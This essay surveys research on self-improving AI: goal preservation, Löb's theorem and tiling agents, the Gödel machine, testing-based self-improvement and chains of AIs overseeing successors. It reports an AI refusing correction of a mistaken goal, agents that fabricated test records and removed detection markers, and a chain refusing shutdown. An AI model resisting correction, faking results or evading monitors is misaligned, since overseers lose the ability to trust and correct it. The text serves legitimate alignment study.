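The program checks the counter after each improvement, since a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour. At counts of 50,000 and 51,000, the AI acts on its own goals. It wants to improve itself only because this should help it be friendly, and it accepts that too much improvement without guidance might make it unfriendly. Yudkowsky conceded that a simple count would miss an AI that made a few very large improvements. It would also miss a slow decline like the one in the six-task example, if the programmers approved each day's changes without noticing what was missing. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous"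 during a controlled ascent.

Eventually the AI would understand its programmers well enough to predict anything they might tell it, so their answers would add almost nothing to what it knew. From then on, Yudkowsky wanted it to act on the answers they would have given for good reasons. He concluded that the ultimate safeguard would be "a transhumanly smart Friendly AI". By then nobody would be able to check its work. The design required it to handle any moral problem at least as well, and as altruistically, as a person would.

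### Rewriting without mistakes

An AI that wants to keep its goals may still damage them by accident. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky compared such an AI to engineers designing a chip with 155 million transistors. They cannot repair the chip after selling it, so they prove beforehand that the design is correct. The theorem-proving programs of the time could not find such a proof alone because there were too many possible steps to try. People could see which way the proof should go but were too unreliable to check billions of steps, so engineers guided the program and a machine verified the result.

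A seed AI might be able to invent a better design for itself, as an engineer would, and then verify that design with the reliability of a machine. This was speculation in 2006, but AI systems now find long proofs about software that people use, and small proof-checking programs confirm them.

A chip's designers need an exact statement of what the chip should do, and nobody has such a statement for friendliness. A seed AI has an advantage over human programmers here because it could try to prove that its successor has the same goal it does, which does not require anyone to define a good goal. But the proof would not show whether the goal is good.

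Keeping the same goal is hard even to define for an AI whose understanding of the world is changing. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls the argument for goal retention a cornerstone of friendly AI, but then questions it. Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it comes to understand humans completely and discovers that they have no souls. The goal no longer refers to anything, so the AI cannot carry it over into its new view of the world. "Happiness" or "consent" might not lose its meaning so completely, but a superintelligence may classify mental states in ways that leave several candidates for what the old word meant.

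Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current goal. An agent that fails to anticipate the effects may change its goal without meaning to. An agent that judges the future by its future goal could give itself one that is always satisfied, and count this as a great success. Gandhi refuses the pill because he meets both conditions, and an engineer would have to show that a real AI meets them too.

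Real systems also choose imperfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that limited knowledge does not by itself make an agent misaligned in the future, but that imperfect optimisation can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially. An agent that optimises imperfectly may alter its goal slightly. It then judges the next change by the altered goal, so it has less reason to reverse the damage. Formal proofs about successors are attractive partly because they might prevent the first small error.

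### What the AI should preserve

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed three problems that the makers of a friendly AI must solve. They have to keep an "invariant", something that stays the same while the AI rewrites itself, choose something nice for the AI to do, and design a framework for the invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He thought keeping the invariant was relatively straightforward in theory, choosing something nice was more difficult, and designing the framework was "the hard part". His later work on Löb's theorem made keeping the invariant look harder.

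The framework has to ensure that the AI's goal is the one its programmers intended. Yudkowsky describes an AI that gets a reward whenever a pleased user presses a button. It may end up filling the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward. The programmers chose a benign goal, pleasing users, but built a machine that valued the reward instead.

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly believes the diamond is in it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B would not help Fred much by handing him box A. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew the facts.

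Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act where these wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and settled the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. It should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and safely instead of guessing.

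This would spare the programmers from settling what is good for everyone. They would write only the initial procedure for working it out, which could then revise or replace itself. But they would have to get that procedure right, and Yudkowsky warned that a suitable name doesn't show that it works. A program labeled "volition-extrapolating" could replace Fred with a potted plant in its calculations and interpret the waving of the leaves.

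### A seed that values smiles

Yudkowsky's other example in that essay is an AI that people train to make them smile. In his 2006 chapter he used it against a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then using what those machines learned as the basic values of more intelligent ones.

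Suppose a seed AI learns to value smiles instead of happiness. While it is weak, it behaves just as a friendly AI would, because being helpful and amusing is the best way for it to get smiles. As it becomes more capable, it may find that drugging people or wiring their facial muscles works better. Once superintelligent, it could stop using people altogether and cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

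Suppose the programmers notice the mistake and offer to replace smiles with well-being as the AI's goal. The AI predicts that ten billion contented people would each smile perhaps 20 times a day, or 200 billion times a day in total. It expects to make trillions of times as many smiling faces if it keeps its present goal, so it refuses the offer for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. It also checks each successor carefully, perhaps with a formal proof, to make sure the successor will value smiles too. The result is a disaster because goal preservation has worked perfectly on a mistaken goal.

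External reference semantics would help here. The AI would treat "make people smile" as a clue to what the programmers wanted, and would revise its interpretation when they objected. The programmers would no longer need to define happiness correctly, but the AI would need to understand "what the programmers wanted" correctly. If it took this to mean whatever sentences they typed, it could type the sentences itself or force people to type them. Yudkowsky warned that a badly designed system of uncertain goals would really be pursuing whatever events or signals could change those goals.

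A machine clever enough to cover the solar system with faces would know that its makers didn't want this, but that knowledge would not by itself give it a reason to act on their wishes. Rob Bensinger made this argument in a 2013 LessWrong essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, in reply to the objection that such a clever machine would understand what people wanted and so avoid the mistake. People who use contraception are in a similar position. They may understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but this does not make them want children.

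Bensinger also pointed out that the programmers have to write the seed before a superintelligence exists to advise them. Until the AI can solve the problem of friendliness, its advice is not good enough. Once it can, its advice is safe to follow only if it already cares about getting the answer right. Its later intelligence therefore cannot replace the work that people have to do at the start.

The argument about timing is weaker now than it was in 2013. Today's language models are not superintelligent, but they can explain in detail why nobody would want a solar system full of smiling faces. Programmers can use this understanding when they train a seed AI, so they do not have to describe human values from scratch. A model can still know what people value without caring about it, and Anthropic's experiments with ethical dilemmas showed how narrowly a model can learn to behave well.

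### What people still have to vouch for

In a 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines, Hibbard objected that *Creating Friendly AI* defines friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could apply. Under the book's final definition, the AI must separate what all humans share from the personalities of particular people, and base its values on the shared part. Yudkowsky expected selfish wishes to cancel out, since each person favours someone different, and altruistic wishes to reinforce one another. Hibbard pointed out that the AI would have to learn an enormous amount about people before it could apply this definition. Until then it would be learning under values its programmers had chosen, and the book set no rigorous standard for those values.

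Hibbard therefore saw the seed as a political problem as well as a technical one. A rich organisation could give its AI starting values that suited the organisation, so he wanted governments to regulate AI development. Yudkowsky expected regulators to favour theories of friendly AI that would not work, and preferred to rely on the choices of the leading researchers. Either way, somebody other than the AI has to judge the starting values. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Hibbard critiqued separately in 2005, faces the same objection. The AI must understand people very well before it can carry out the extrapolation, and something else has to guide it until then.

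Hibbard did not dispute that such agents would protect their goals, and his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Omohundro's argument. By 2006, as Yudkowsky's chapter of that year notes, Hibbard had replaced his original proposal with a two-layer one. People's expressions of agreement would train the AI to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its actions. People could then correct an AI that mistook smiles for happiness, as long as it could not obtain their agreement by deceiving or forcing them.

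All this suggests a compromise between the two proposals, in which people verify only a simple, sound learner and leave it to learn the rest. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think this might be feasible. Human genes contain limited information about how to build the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, yet the hippocampus stores a lifetime of memories. The mechanism that does the learning may be small enough for people to examine, even though what a mind learns has no obvious limit.

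A sound learner would not mistake smiles for happiness. If all the happy people in its examples were smiling, it would recognise that the examples fitted both "smiles" and "happiness", and would ask about somebody who was happy without smiling. This works only if the learner considers happiness as a possibility and judges correctly how far to trust the answers. The values it learns must also guide its actions, because a machine could form a perfectly accurate picture of human values and use it only to manipulate people.

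Simplicity is much easier to achieve than soundness. The procedure that trains today's neural networks is already simple enough for people to read and check. But when several goals would produce equally good behaviour in training, the procedure settles on parameters that work, without keeping track of all those goals or including any step for finding out which one its makers intended.

The seed-AI proposal makes the human task smaller because, if it works, nobody has to understand a superintelligence or write out everything people value. But people still have to vouch for how the seed learns, how it decides whom to believe, and how it judges changes to itself. They also have to vouch that it will act on what it learns.

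## Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

A seed AI that judges its own changes must judge them extremely well because, as Yudkowsky told Sotala, small independent risks add up over many changes. For the chance of any corruption in a billion changes to stay around 0.1%, the chance per change must be no more than one in a trillion.

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would still hold after a billion changes in a row, and he wrote that testing could not supply it. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and whose values may drift until it is intelligent enough to guarantee its own changes. From then on, it would keep whatever values it happened to have.

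Ruling out very rare failures by testing takes too many trials. If n independent trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a kind of change goes wrong less than once in a trillion times, an AI would have to try it about three trillion times without a failure. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky therefore suggests something like mathematical proof for changes that could be catastrophic, such as those to code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. The proofs would all rest on the same axioms, so doubt about the axioms would not grow with the number of changes.

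### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for an AI that works this way, which he called the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describe it as the theoretical ceiling for self-improving machines. It has four steps:

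1. Designers give the machine a starting program and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about its surroundings and the reward it should maximise.
2. While one part of the program acts in the world, another part searches for proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring more expected reward than carrying on without it.
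4. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

Suppose the machine takes ten seconds to plan each delivery route, and it discovers a method that takes one second. Before switching, it has to prove that the time saved is worth more than the time the switch takes, and that any loss in route quality does not cancel the gain.

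"Carrying on" includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better must account for that chance. Schmidhuber could therefore show that each rewrite is the best choice available, given the axioms and what the machine can prove from them. Like any system that requires proof, the machine would miss improvements that have none. It would also judge each rewrite by the reward its designers had specified, so it would preserve a bad specification just as it would a good one. Nobody has built a general AI on this plan, partly because there are far too many possible proofs to search.

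Later rewrites add a further difficulty, because the new program will also rewrite itself whenever it finds a suitable proof. To calculate how much reward the new program will bring, the machine has to determine whether those later proofs are reliable, but a theorem in logic limits what it can prove about them.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose a simpler AI acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The AI may be able to prove from the successor's code that the successor will act only on proofs in T. But it cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a more intelligent successor will think of actions that the AI has not. To approve the successor, the AI needs the general statement that any action T proves to be safe is safe.

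Although the AI already acts on proofs in T, T cannot prove that whatever it proves is true unless it also proves every false statement. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, which covers any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P itself.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as the contrary program in the halting problem runs the checker on its own code. Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in arithmetic. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then P". The argument goes as follows:

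1. Suppose T proves S. T can then also prove the statement "T proves S", because confirming a proof is a mechanical calculation. P follows from S and this statement together, so T proves P. All this reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with the result of step 1, this gives "if T proves S, then P". That sentence is S, so T proves S.
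3. Since T proves S, it also proves "T proves S". P follows from the two together, so T proves P.

The argument works for any statement P. If P is "0 = 1", it shows that a system able to prove that it never proves 0 = 1 would prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. P could also be "it is safe to release this virus". If T proved "if T proves that the release is safe, then it is safe", T would also prove that the release is safe. If T proved such a statement for every action, as the AI wanted, T would prove every action safe, and the AI could learn nothing from its proofs.

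### Successors with weaker systems

T can, however, prove that everything a weaker system proves is true. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 adds the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. An AI that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that reasons in T99, which can approve one that reasons in T98. After a hundred generations, the chain reaches an AI that reasons in T0, which cannot approve a successor that relies on ordinary arithmetic. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

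The countdown alone may not matter much. Designers could start at level 10^100, which takes only a few symbols to write. Even if the AI used up a billion levels every second, they would last 10^91 seconds, far longer than the universe has existed.

The AI also could not approve a successor exactly like itself, which is more troubling. If it leaves its own program running until tomorrow, it in effect has such a successor. By its own standard, the AI should therefore replace itself with a weaker reasoner overnight, even though nothing has gone wrong with its reasoning. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems in this field, lists "naturalistic self-trust" among the remaining concerns.

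The obstacle arises only if the original AI must approve its successor in advance. If the original AI keeps running, it can check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts, without needing a general statement about all of them. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a slower AI might keep up. But the successor would then depend on the original AI for every decision, so nobody could retire the original.

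Löb's theorem can also let programs trust each other. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This conditional is provable in the programs' logic, so by Löb's theorem P is provable too, and both programs cooperate. The method works because the programs make P true by acting on its proof. Proving that a virus is safe does not make it safe, so a seed AI cannot use this method to justify trusting its successor's conduct.

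### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky's 2013 post introduced a paper in which he and Herreshoff looked for ways around the obstacle. Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at two MIRI workshops. The paper studies agents that "tile", which means they approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, and those approve further ones, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

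Herreshoff's method used an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Because there is no last system, every system can trust the next. But this trust leads to a problem called the procrastination paradox. For example, an AI might have the sole goal of pressing a button at some point, and put it off whenever it can prove that a later version will do it. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or put it off. Tomorrow's version will put it off only if it has proved that a still later version will press it, and today's version trusts such proofs. So today's version concludes that a later version will press the button in either case, and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

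The paradox arises for goals that require something to happen eventually, but not for bans. Suppose an AI proves that it will never delete a certain file, and then deletes it on Tuesday. In a world simple enough to describe exactly, a full record of events through Tuesday would be a proof that the AI did delete the file, so its proof system would be inconsistent. To show that its successor will obey a ban, an AI therefore needs to know only that the successor's proof system is consistent, which is a weaker claim than that everything the system proves is true. The "consistency waterfall", a modification of Herreshoff's method, relies on this weaker claim and avoids the paradox.

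Another method, parametric polymorphism, lets an AI and its successor use exactly the same axioms. These include a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. When the successor proves a statement about κ, the AI may accept the same statement about κ − 1. Each handover lowers this number by one, so the AI cannot put off pressing the button for ever. However, the AI can only prove results about some unspecified finite number of steps ahead.

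According to *Vingean Reflection*, both of these methods avoid the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The post admits that researchers are still dissatisfied with them but have not explained clearly enough why. One plausible reason is that the methods, which work by careful choice of axioms, let an AI trust its successor but do little to explain why that trust is reasonable.

### Reasoning about a more intelligent successor

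Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this research in a report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). An AI cannot predict the actions of a more intelligent successor in detail, so it has to reason about them abstractly, which they call Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists this as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents. The others are realistic models of the world, decision theory, and uncertainty about logical facts.

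The usual mathematical model of a rational agent fails to represent this situation. In that model, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. To value a successor this way, the agent would have to work out what the successor would do in every situation and how well each action would turn out, so the successor could do nothing its maker had not already thought of. Proof is a better model, because an AI can prove that a successor will take only actions of a certain kind without knowing which ones. Fallenstein and Soares think real AI systems are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they consider proof the best formal model available.

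In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of the theory in HOL4, a program that helps people write and check proofs. They added a version of the principle "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, the logic of HOL4 cannot prove this principle on its own, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed the existence of an extremely large infinite set. They used this set to build a model of the logic inside the logic, and ensured that P had the same meaning inside and outside the model. They extended the tool to programs that replace themselves by assuming an endless series of such sets.

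They had shown that a computer could check arguments of this type, but had not built a self-improving AI that used them. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, still described reasoning about one's own future rewrites as an open and challenging problem.

The proof about the Lean checker con-leche makes a similar extra assumption, that set theory is consistent. It needed some assumption of this kind because Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Mathematicians have worked with standard set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and most are content to assume there is none. A seed AI could explicitly make the same assumption, and the safety proof for every generation would then carry the same small risk that set theory is inconsistent.

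### From proof to probability

An AI that acts outside a computer can rarely prove what will happen, so it must rely on probabilities. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could offer only a very crude extension of their methods to probabilistic agents. One reason is that new information never invalidates a proof but can easily change a probability. A proof-based AI can let an untrusted program suggest ideas, because it only has to check the proofs that come with them. If the suggestions come with evidence instead, the program could mislead the AI by supplying only the evidence on one side, even if all of it is true.

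Using probabilities also helps, because Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. The argument requires T to prove outright that whatever it proves is true, whereas an AI could be 99.9% sure that its successor's conclusions are right. Independent doubts of that size would still be disastrous over a billion changes, but the overall risk would be tolerable if most of the 0.1% came from a single shared doubt, such as whether the successors' common method of reasoning is sound.

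In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements. It sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

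Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it assumes that more calculation will lead it to give a statement a probability above 90%, then under that assumption it already gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. A seed AI needs this kind of trust in beliefs it cannot yet calculate. But the result holds only in the long run and sets no useful limit on errors at any given time. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. And the result covers trust in beliefs, whereas a seed AI has to decide whether to trust actions, possibly those of a successor with a different design.

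In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in terms of actions. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

They begin with an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every situation it might meet. They assume that the world is "fair", so that results depend on how the agent behaves and not, for example, on which type of processor it uses. They prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself. Any self-modification leads to some pattern of outward behaviour, and the agent could have chosen a policy that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. In a fair world, that policy would do equally well.

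Demski and colleagues do not find this satisfying, because no powerful agent could work out every response in one enormous calculation, and an agent that did so would never have to trust a later decision. They therefore consider an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent believes it will probably choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one, even though choosing green both times would earn more. An agent that knew this about itself would have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

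Their main theorem shows that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it does not know which actions it will take later. It knows only the rule by which it will choose them. The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and cannot cause further modifications.
- The world is fair in a more detailed sense.
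- Coordination problems like the one with the buttons do not arise.
- The agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew the choice.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also expect some restriction on modifications to remain even in more realistic theorems. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

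An agent that "never strictly prefers" a modification could still make one it is indifferent to, or make one by accident. The theorem rules out a motive for changing, but an engineer would also want to rule out mistakes.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about later choices by allowing the agent's estimate to be slightly wrong. The error does not grow in the final result, so a modification can look better than making no change by at most the size of the error. But the error must shrink towards zero for all modifications together as the agent learns. Otherwise there may always be some modification that looks slightly attractive.

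In a discussion of *seeking collaborators*, an appeal for help with tiling research, one contributor reports losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. The contributor thinks that results about probability can be strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Research has largely moved from getting around the obstacle to describing agents that never meet it, though people are still far from being able to build such agents.

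### Keeping the checker outside

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates self-modification with proof on a small scale. The system is a programming language in which a program can change the rules for running programs. The system accepts a change only with a proof, checked by Lean, that whatever worked before still works in the same way.

In this language, (+ 1 2) means "add 1 and 2". Originally, (2 3 4) has no meaning, because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number in that position multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a proposal to double every numerical result, because no proof can show that existing programs would still give the same results. A program can change a gate's rules only by passing another gate one level up. A language model could write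 both the proposals and the proofs, because people only have to trust Lean's kernel.

Amin regards Lenat's Eurisko as an earlier self-modifying system that nobody could govern, because this kind of proof-checking was out of reach in the 1980s. The new system avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that everything its checker accepts is true. Each change preserves a property, so any number of changes preserves it. People who trust Lean can draw that conclusion from outside the system.

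A seed AI could follow a similar rule, building a successor only if it could prove that the successor would act solely on proofs in T and would build its own successors by the same rule. This is a statement about what the successor's code does, so the AI can prove it without first proving that T is reliable. If T is reliable, as people outside the system may have good reason to believe, every action by every AI in the chain will be safe.

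Under this approach, the AI can follow a rule without being able to justify it. If the AI keeps the rule only because it expects good results, it must ask whether T's proofs lead to good results, and the obstacle returns. The rule therefore has to be part of what the AI values, or lie in code that the AI cannot change. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post proposed an AI with fixed procedures for thinking and deciding, in which only the beliefs could change, but noted that a fixed goal makes sense only given certain beliefs, so a change in beliefs can alter what the goal amounts to. This happened to Tegmark's AI when it found that people had no souls.

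Amin's gate also protects a property that, unlike friendliness, has an exact definition and concerns only the language.

### Improvement by testing

The self-improving systems that researchers have built rely mainly on tests. Ren and colleagues divide them into two types. Some change the parameters of the underlying model, which is slower but makes the gains last. Others change the software around the model, such as its instructions, memory and tools, which is faster and easier to undo. Both types use feedback from tasks or from a model's own judgements instead of a proof.

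The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the proofs. It begins with one coding agent and repeats these steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive.
2. Let that agent propose and make a change to its own code.
3. Try the changed version on programming tasks with automatic tests.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

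The archive keeps some agents with low scores, because a poor version may lead to a good one several changes later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On a second set, which covered several programming languages, the score rose from about 14% to about 31%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so all the gains came from the code around it.

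Zhang and colleagues also saw that an agent can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Some agents falsely reported that they had run checks on their code and fabricated a record of the results. The researchers then used markers in the records to detect this, and scored agents on how rarely it happened. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. A change that corrupts an agent's goals could similarly pass a test of friendliness while disabling the means of detecting the corruption. Zhang's team discovered the removal because they could read the code and the records. They also ran the agents in an isolated environment with limits on time and access.

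Wang's 2018 model shows why the measure of success is important. It contains a fixed set of programs, each of which generates others with certain probabilities. The system keeps a new program if it scores better than the current one. In simulations with up to about a million programs, the time needed to find the best one grew only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. But the search relied on scores that Wang had to calculate beforehand, which took longer than going through every program to find the best.

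Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s recorded its changes and undid those that did not lead to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. This weakens the argument that errors accumulate, because a mistake need not be permanent. But the algorithm works only for mistakes that reduce the reward, and an AI whose goals have changed may earn just as much as before, or more.

### Whether real systems need the proofs

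The success of testing strengthens an objection that a critic raised in 2013 in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. The critic argued that researchers could model a self-improving AI in a huge number of ways. It might resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts how it values positions by counting which values win more games. The critic saw no reason to expect a model based on formal logic to be the relevant one, and thought researchers should wait until they knew what advanced AI would look like.

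Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise failure is more useful than a vague discussion. He compared the work to describing how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. Such a description is a long way from Deep Blue, but people who could not give one would be too confused about the game to build a real chess computer. He would also have welcomed a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping the same prices for whatever people value for its own sake. He denied that anyone needed to solve Löb's problem to build a general AI, and said his concern was with building a friendly one that could modify itself.

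The critic was largely right about the technology. Leading AI systems are trained networks that do not choose their actions by finding proofs, and they have become very capable without any solution to the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky's distinction still stands, though. Tests on programming tasks can show that a change has made an agent better at programming, but not whether it has left the agent's goals intact.

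The case for proof also depends on how many changes there will be. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor can perform about 10^15 operations one after another in a week. If a seed AI made a billion successive changes in that week, it would have only about a million operations for each, which is very little for designing a change and proving it safe. A laboratory that builds a series of models makes far fewer relevant changes. If each of ten successors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupted goals, the overall risk is about 1%. An AI that could not make each change safely enough might make fewer of them, and a friendly one would have good reason to do so.

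The risks from successive changes to an AI may depend on one another. Training a network involves many small changes to its parameters, and later changes often correct earlier ones. Developers can also restore an old version if they discover that a new one has gone wrong. These protections last only while people can recognise a corrupted goal and the AI cannot prevent them from acting. Proof would therefore be most useful for the small part of a system whose failure nobody could undo, such as the code that decides which later changes to accept.

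## A chain of AIs in which each checks the next

When an AI rewrites itself, the version that approved the change disappears. Developers could instead keep that version running to oversee the new one. They would first build an AI simple enough for them to understand and trust. That AI would vouch for a slightly more capable one, which would vouch for another, and so on up to an AI that no human could assess.

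### Armstrong's proposal

In 2007, Stuart Armstrong wrote a paper proposing such a chain. Armstrong (2008) summarised it for a mailing list in *Chaining God* and asked readers how it might be wrong. He granted that limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent "GodAI" seems ridiculous, but argued that a chain would make it possible.

He thought that neither a single wish nor coherent extrapolated volition would be enough to make an AI friendly. Instead, the most advanced AI would predict what would happen under various moral systems, and people would decide whether they found the results acceptable. He believed people often have no idea what a decision will lead to but are good at judging the consequences once they see them. Town councillors, for example, may not know what a new rent law will do over thirty years, but they can say whether they would want to live in the resulting town.

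Each AI may be only a little more capable than its maker, so that its maker can still understand it. Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, an encyclopedia entry on the proposal, lists what people should do when something goes wrong:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An AI in the chain says that it is untrustworthy, or someone else says so | Collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch |
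| The chain passes its checks but acts in an untrustworthy way | Start again from scratch |
| The chain keeps failing, or an AI says that the chain is holding up further progress | Accept the limit, or accept an untrustworthy AI |
| The chain refuses to let people shut it down, and can stop them | Negotiate and hope for the best |
| The chain breaks without anyone noticing | None: humanity is "probably doomed" |

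Starting again helps only with failures that people can see. If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a trustworthy AI at the top, a 60% chance of failing visibly and a 10% chance of breaking invisibly, people who start again after every visible failure will end up with a trustworthy AI 75% of the time and an invisible break 25% of the time. The diagnostic information is therefore essential, because people have to improve the design between attempts instead of repeating it until something passes.

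The method is also slow, because every restart goes back to an AI that humans can understand and every improvement has to stay small. According to Alignment Forum, Armstrong thought a chain was unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future, because it would learn only from the values people have now. He was willing to settle for a "suitably great" future that did not kill everyone.

### Trust in place of friendliness

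In a seminar abstract, Armstrong claimed that the idea reduces friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust". People would need AIs that report honestly and do what they say. They could then work out what they want by choosing among the futures the AIs describe, rather than having to define their values before building the first AI. He called the procedure political as well as imperfect because the result would depend on who chose and how.

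Honesty is a narrower requirement than friendliness, but someone still has to build an honest first AI, and each AI has to recognise honesty in a more capable successor. This is easier, though still not trivial, when each AI is only slightly more capable than the last. Developers cannot always keep the steps that small, because a minor design change sometimes produces a large jump in ability.

LessWrong's *AGI Chaining*, which preserves earlier versions of the same entry, contrasts the chain with a single self-improving seed AI. Each AI in the chain stays at its own level after producing its successor so that it can keep communicating with its makers. If a seed AI corrupts its goals during a rewrite, the corrupted version decides what happens next. In a chain, AI 6 would still be running with its own goals intact if AI 7's were corrupted, and could warn AI 5. Checking AI 7's actions one at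 a time also avoids the Löbian obstacle, though it slows AI 7 down.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the objection about self-modifying systems to a tower of supervisors. If the supervisors modify themselves, certifying every stage does not certify that safety will persist. Armstrong's AIs avoid part of this difficulty because they don't modify themselves. But the AI at the top might keep changing, and the AI below it would have to check every change.

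### The arithmetic of twenty links

Suppose a chain has 20 links, and whenever a trustworthy AI approves the next one, the next one has a 99% chance of being trustworthy too. If errors at different links are independent, the chance that all 20 links hold is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each link could fail only about once in 2,000 times.

All the AIs might also share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same data or because the first AI passed on a flaw. If there is an additional 10% chance of a shared blind spot that lets an untrustworthy AI through, the chain holds only 74% of the time.

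The overseers lower in the chain improve these odds if they notice mistakes after the event. If they catch and repair 90% of the ordinary errors before any harm results, each link fails only once in 1,000 times. They cannot repair an error that none of them can see, so the blind spot remains:

| | No repair | 90% of ordinary errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 82% | 98% |
| With a 10% chance of a shared blind spot | 74% | 88% |

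With repair, 12 percentage points of risk remain. The blind spot accounts for about 10 of them, and adding more overseers of the same kind would not reduce those 10 points.

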